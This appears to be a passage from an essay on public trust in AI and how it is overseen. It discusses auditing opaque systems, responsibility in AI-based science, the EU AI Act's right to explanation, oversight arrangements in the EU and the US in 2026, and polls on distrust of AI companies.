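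A more moderate reply is that auditors can find many faults without fully understanding the system. The program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk is an example. An auditor could have discovered the problem by asking how hospitals had treated those patients, without examining the program's weights. Medicines regulators have likewise approved drugs that nobody could fully explain, and withdrawn some after side effects appeared.

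This reply works well for a system that does one job in fairly stable conditions, but less well for a chatbot, because no set of tests resembles everything people will ask it. Inspectors therefore need to keep watching chatbots after release and be able to act on what they find. They also need enough skill to challenge the companies' engineers. Knowles and Richards recall that when Congress questioned Facebook in public, legislators seemed to know too little about technology to write good rules for it.

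### Somebody to answer for the result

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) raises a problem about responsibility. No scientist on a large team can check everything her colleagues do, so she has to trust them not to invent data, cut corners or steal her ideas. Many philosophers think this is moral trust, which we can place only in someone who can take responsibility. Scientists support it with training, peer review and careful records, but then they have to trust the reviewers and record keepers.

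Traditional instruments fit easily into this network. A biologist doesn't have to understand her microscope, because somebody else does and can answer for it. But if she uses an AI tool that is opaque even to its developers, nobody can vouch for it in this way, and the tool can't take responsibility for itself. Its results may also depend on value judgements that no person knowingly made, such as whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. Koskinen argues that such tools break the network of trust.

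She thinks Durán and Formanek's reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque tools, but that it justifies only reliance and leaves out responsibility. She also considers a reply that treats the scientist and her tool as a single agent, for which the scientist is responsible. But the scientist then has to be able to notice when the tool goes wrong. She would probably notice if it labeled a seagull a toaster, but she could easily miss an equally serious error that looked plausible.

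The comparison with opaque human brains doesn't persuade Koskinen either. Scientists have to justify their claims in public, whatever went on in their heads, and other people can check the justification. An AI tool may produce a result with no such justification. Koskinen accepts that opacity isn't a worry when scientists use AI only to find ideas and justify them separately. If a program suggests a drug, for example, doctors can test it in a trial. Her objection applies when the output is itself the evidence, for instance when a classifier sorts a million images that nobody will look at again.

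I think she is right that somebody has to be responsible, but that may take less knowledge than she supposes. A drug company can answer for how it ran its trials and whether it hid a side effect, even if it doesn't know why the drug works. The law can also hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. A hospital could take responsibility for choosing an AI tool, testing it and using it only where the tests apply. It couldn't promise that each output was right, but patients would know whom to blame. Holding organizations responsible in this way would also stop companies from blaming their software, as Joanna Bryson fears they will.

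### Reasons for the people affected

Even a perfectly run inspectorate might not satisfy someone whose loan application an algorithm rejected, because she may think the bank owes her a reason whether or not she trusts its software. Kathryn, whose pets' prescriptions made her look like a drug abuser, could have trusted American medical regulation completely and still needed to know what had produced her score.

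The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, recognises this claim. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including those that score credit or help decide who gets benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the organisation to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

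The right was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But an amendment that came into force that July delayed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since the right covers only high-risk systems, people probably can't count on it before then.

Europeans already have a similar right under data protection law. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in this position are entitled to learn how the check used their data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be. Vaassen recommends this kind of causal explanation, and Maria's letter about her missed payments is an example.

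Knowles and Richards want the public to be able to contest AI systems, and they expect lawsuits to help regulators develop their rules. But they doubt that an account of a system's inner workings is what people need, because people can't learn from it who decided that the system was good enough, or why.

Reasons can also help the institution find mistakes. The employee who reviews 100 of the benefits office's 1,000 decisions may find only one of its ten mistakes. If the office gave all claimants reasons for its decisions, they could check their own cases, whose facts they know well. If half of the ten claimants with wrong decisions noticed and appealed, the office would learn of five mistakes. This would work only for mistakes that cost claimants money, because few people appeal when they get too much.

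### Oversight in late 2026

The kind of institution Knowles and Richards describe needs inspectors, independence from AI companies, and penalties that the public can see. By late 2026, governments and companies had set up several arrangements with some of these features.

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

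A large fine deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If breaking a rule would earn it €150 million, and it cares only about money, that fine deters it only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 25%. The public also learns little from the power to fine until the Commission uses it to impose a visible penalty. These powers concern the companies that make general-purpose models, and the EU has postponed most of the rules that would help Maria or the woman on benefits.

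The United States has relied more on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so it provides no legal penalty for breaking it. An outside auditor is better than having companies check themselves, but an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient.

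The administration has also set up an AI task force. VietTimes' *60% cử tri Mỹ cho rằng chính quyền Trump xem nhẹ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a White House official said its aim was to keep the United States ahead of the rest of the world. That aim could conflict with strict inspection. The FAA had a similar conflict between promoting aviation and regulating it until Congress removed its duty to promote in 1996.

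Illinois has put AI audits into law, which makes them harder for a company to abandon than a promise. The auditors' independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that September. Evaluators inside a company could learn far more than auditors who see only its finished documents. But a company that invites evaluators in could presumably also ask them to leave.

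| | Inspection | Independence | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Can demand documents and evaluate models | A public body that can appoint independent experts | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Partial, since the companies police themselves | None in law |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators work inside the company | Outsiders, but there at the company's invitation | None of their own |

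Only the Commission clearly has all three on paper. The embedded evaluators may turn out to be the best informed, and they would be more useful if they could report their findings to a regulator with the power to act on them.

### Whether people distrust AI or its makers

Knowles and Richards think people distrust AI mainly because they see nobody making it safe, and that a lack of understanding has little to do with their distrust. If so, even people who use AI a lot should want more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found this in October. Sixty-six percent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support was high even among the heaviest AI users. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

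Demand for stricter rules crosses party lines. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that VietTimes covers, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters favoured them. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of Big Tech also crosses party lines.

However, Americans have a low opinion of the people who would write the rules. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration took AI's risks too lightly, and 54% thought the same of Congress. In an AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

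British polls show similar results. Only 43% of people trust companies that use AI in their services, and 41% trust government agencies to manage AI-related data well, according to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*. These figures come from EY, a consultancy with a commercial interest in advising companies on trust. When YouGov asked Britons how their trust in AI had changed over the past year, 20% said it had risen, 24% that it had fallen and half that it had stayed the same.

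People distrust AI's makers and overseers as well as AI itself, and Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that this distrust extends to the executives who promote AI. This doesn't show that distrust of AI is mostly distrust of its makers. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that 59% of Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 50% for Big Tech. If people simply disliked large technology firms, the two figures should be closer, so AI itself probably makes some difference. Tobacco and gambling firms are still far more unpopular in Britain than AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*.

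People's views of AI could also shape their opinion of the companies that make it. A translator who had no opinion of OpenAI may come to dislike it because she expects AI to take her job. Hale reports that people who use AI daily view AI companies favourably on balance, while 76% of people who don't use it view them unfavourably. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

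Many of people's fears about AI have little to do with whether the systems work. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll in which 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 54% saw a high risk that it would increase inequality. A more reliable system would not calm these fears, and might make them worse, because employers would have more reason to buy it. Safety inspectors couldn't do much about these fears either. In the same poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. This gap fits Knowles and Richards's distinction between the public and users, but is fairly small.

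Regulators can't do much to make people trust a technology if people distrust the regulators, as vaccines show. Vaccines already have much of what Knowles and Richards want for AI, including trials, licences, records and officials who can withdraw a product. Yet the share of Americans who consider vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, according to IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*. The article attributes the decline mainly to falling trust in institutions, including a belief among many sceptics that the drug industry controls its regulators.

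This may be why Americans would most like independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate AI, as Navigator Research found. Such experts can inspect systems and publish what they find, but only a government can entitle them to evidence or punish a company that ignores them. Air accident investigators have a workable version of this arrangement. They have a legal right to the evidence and publish their own conclusions, but leave penalties to others.
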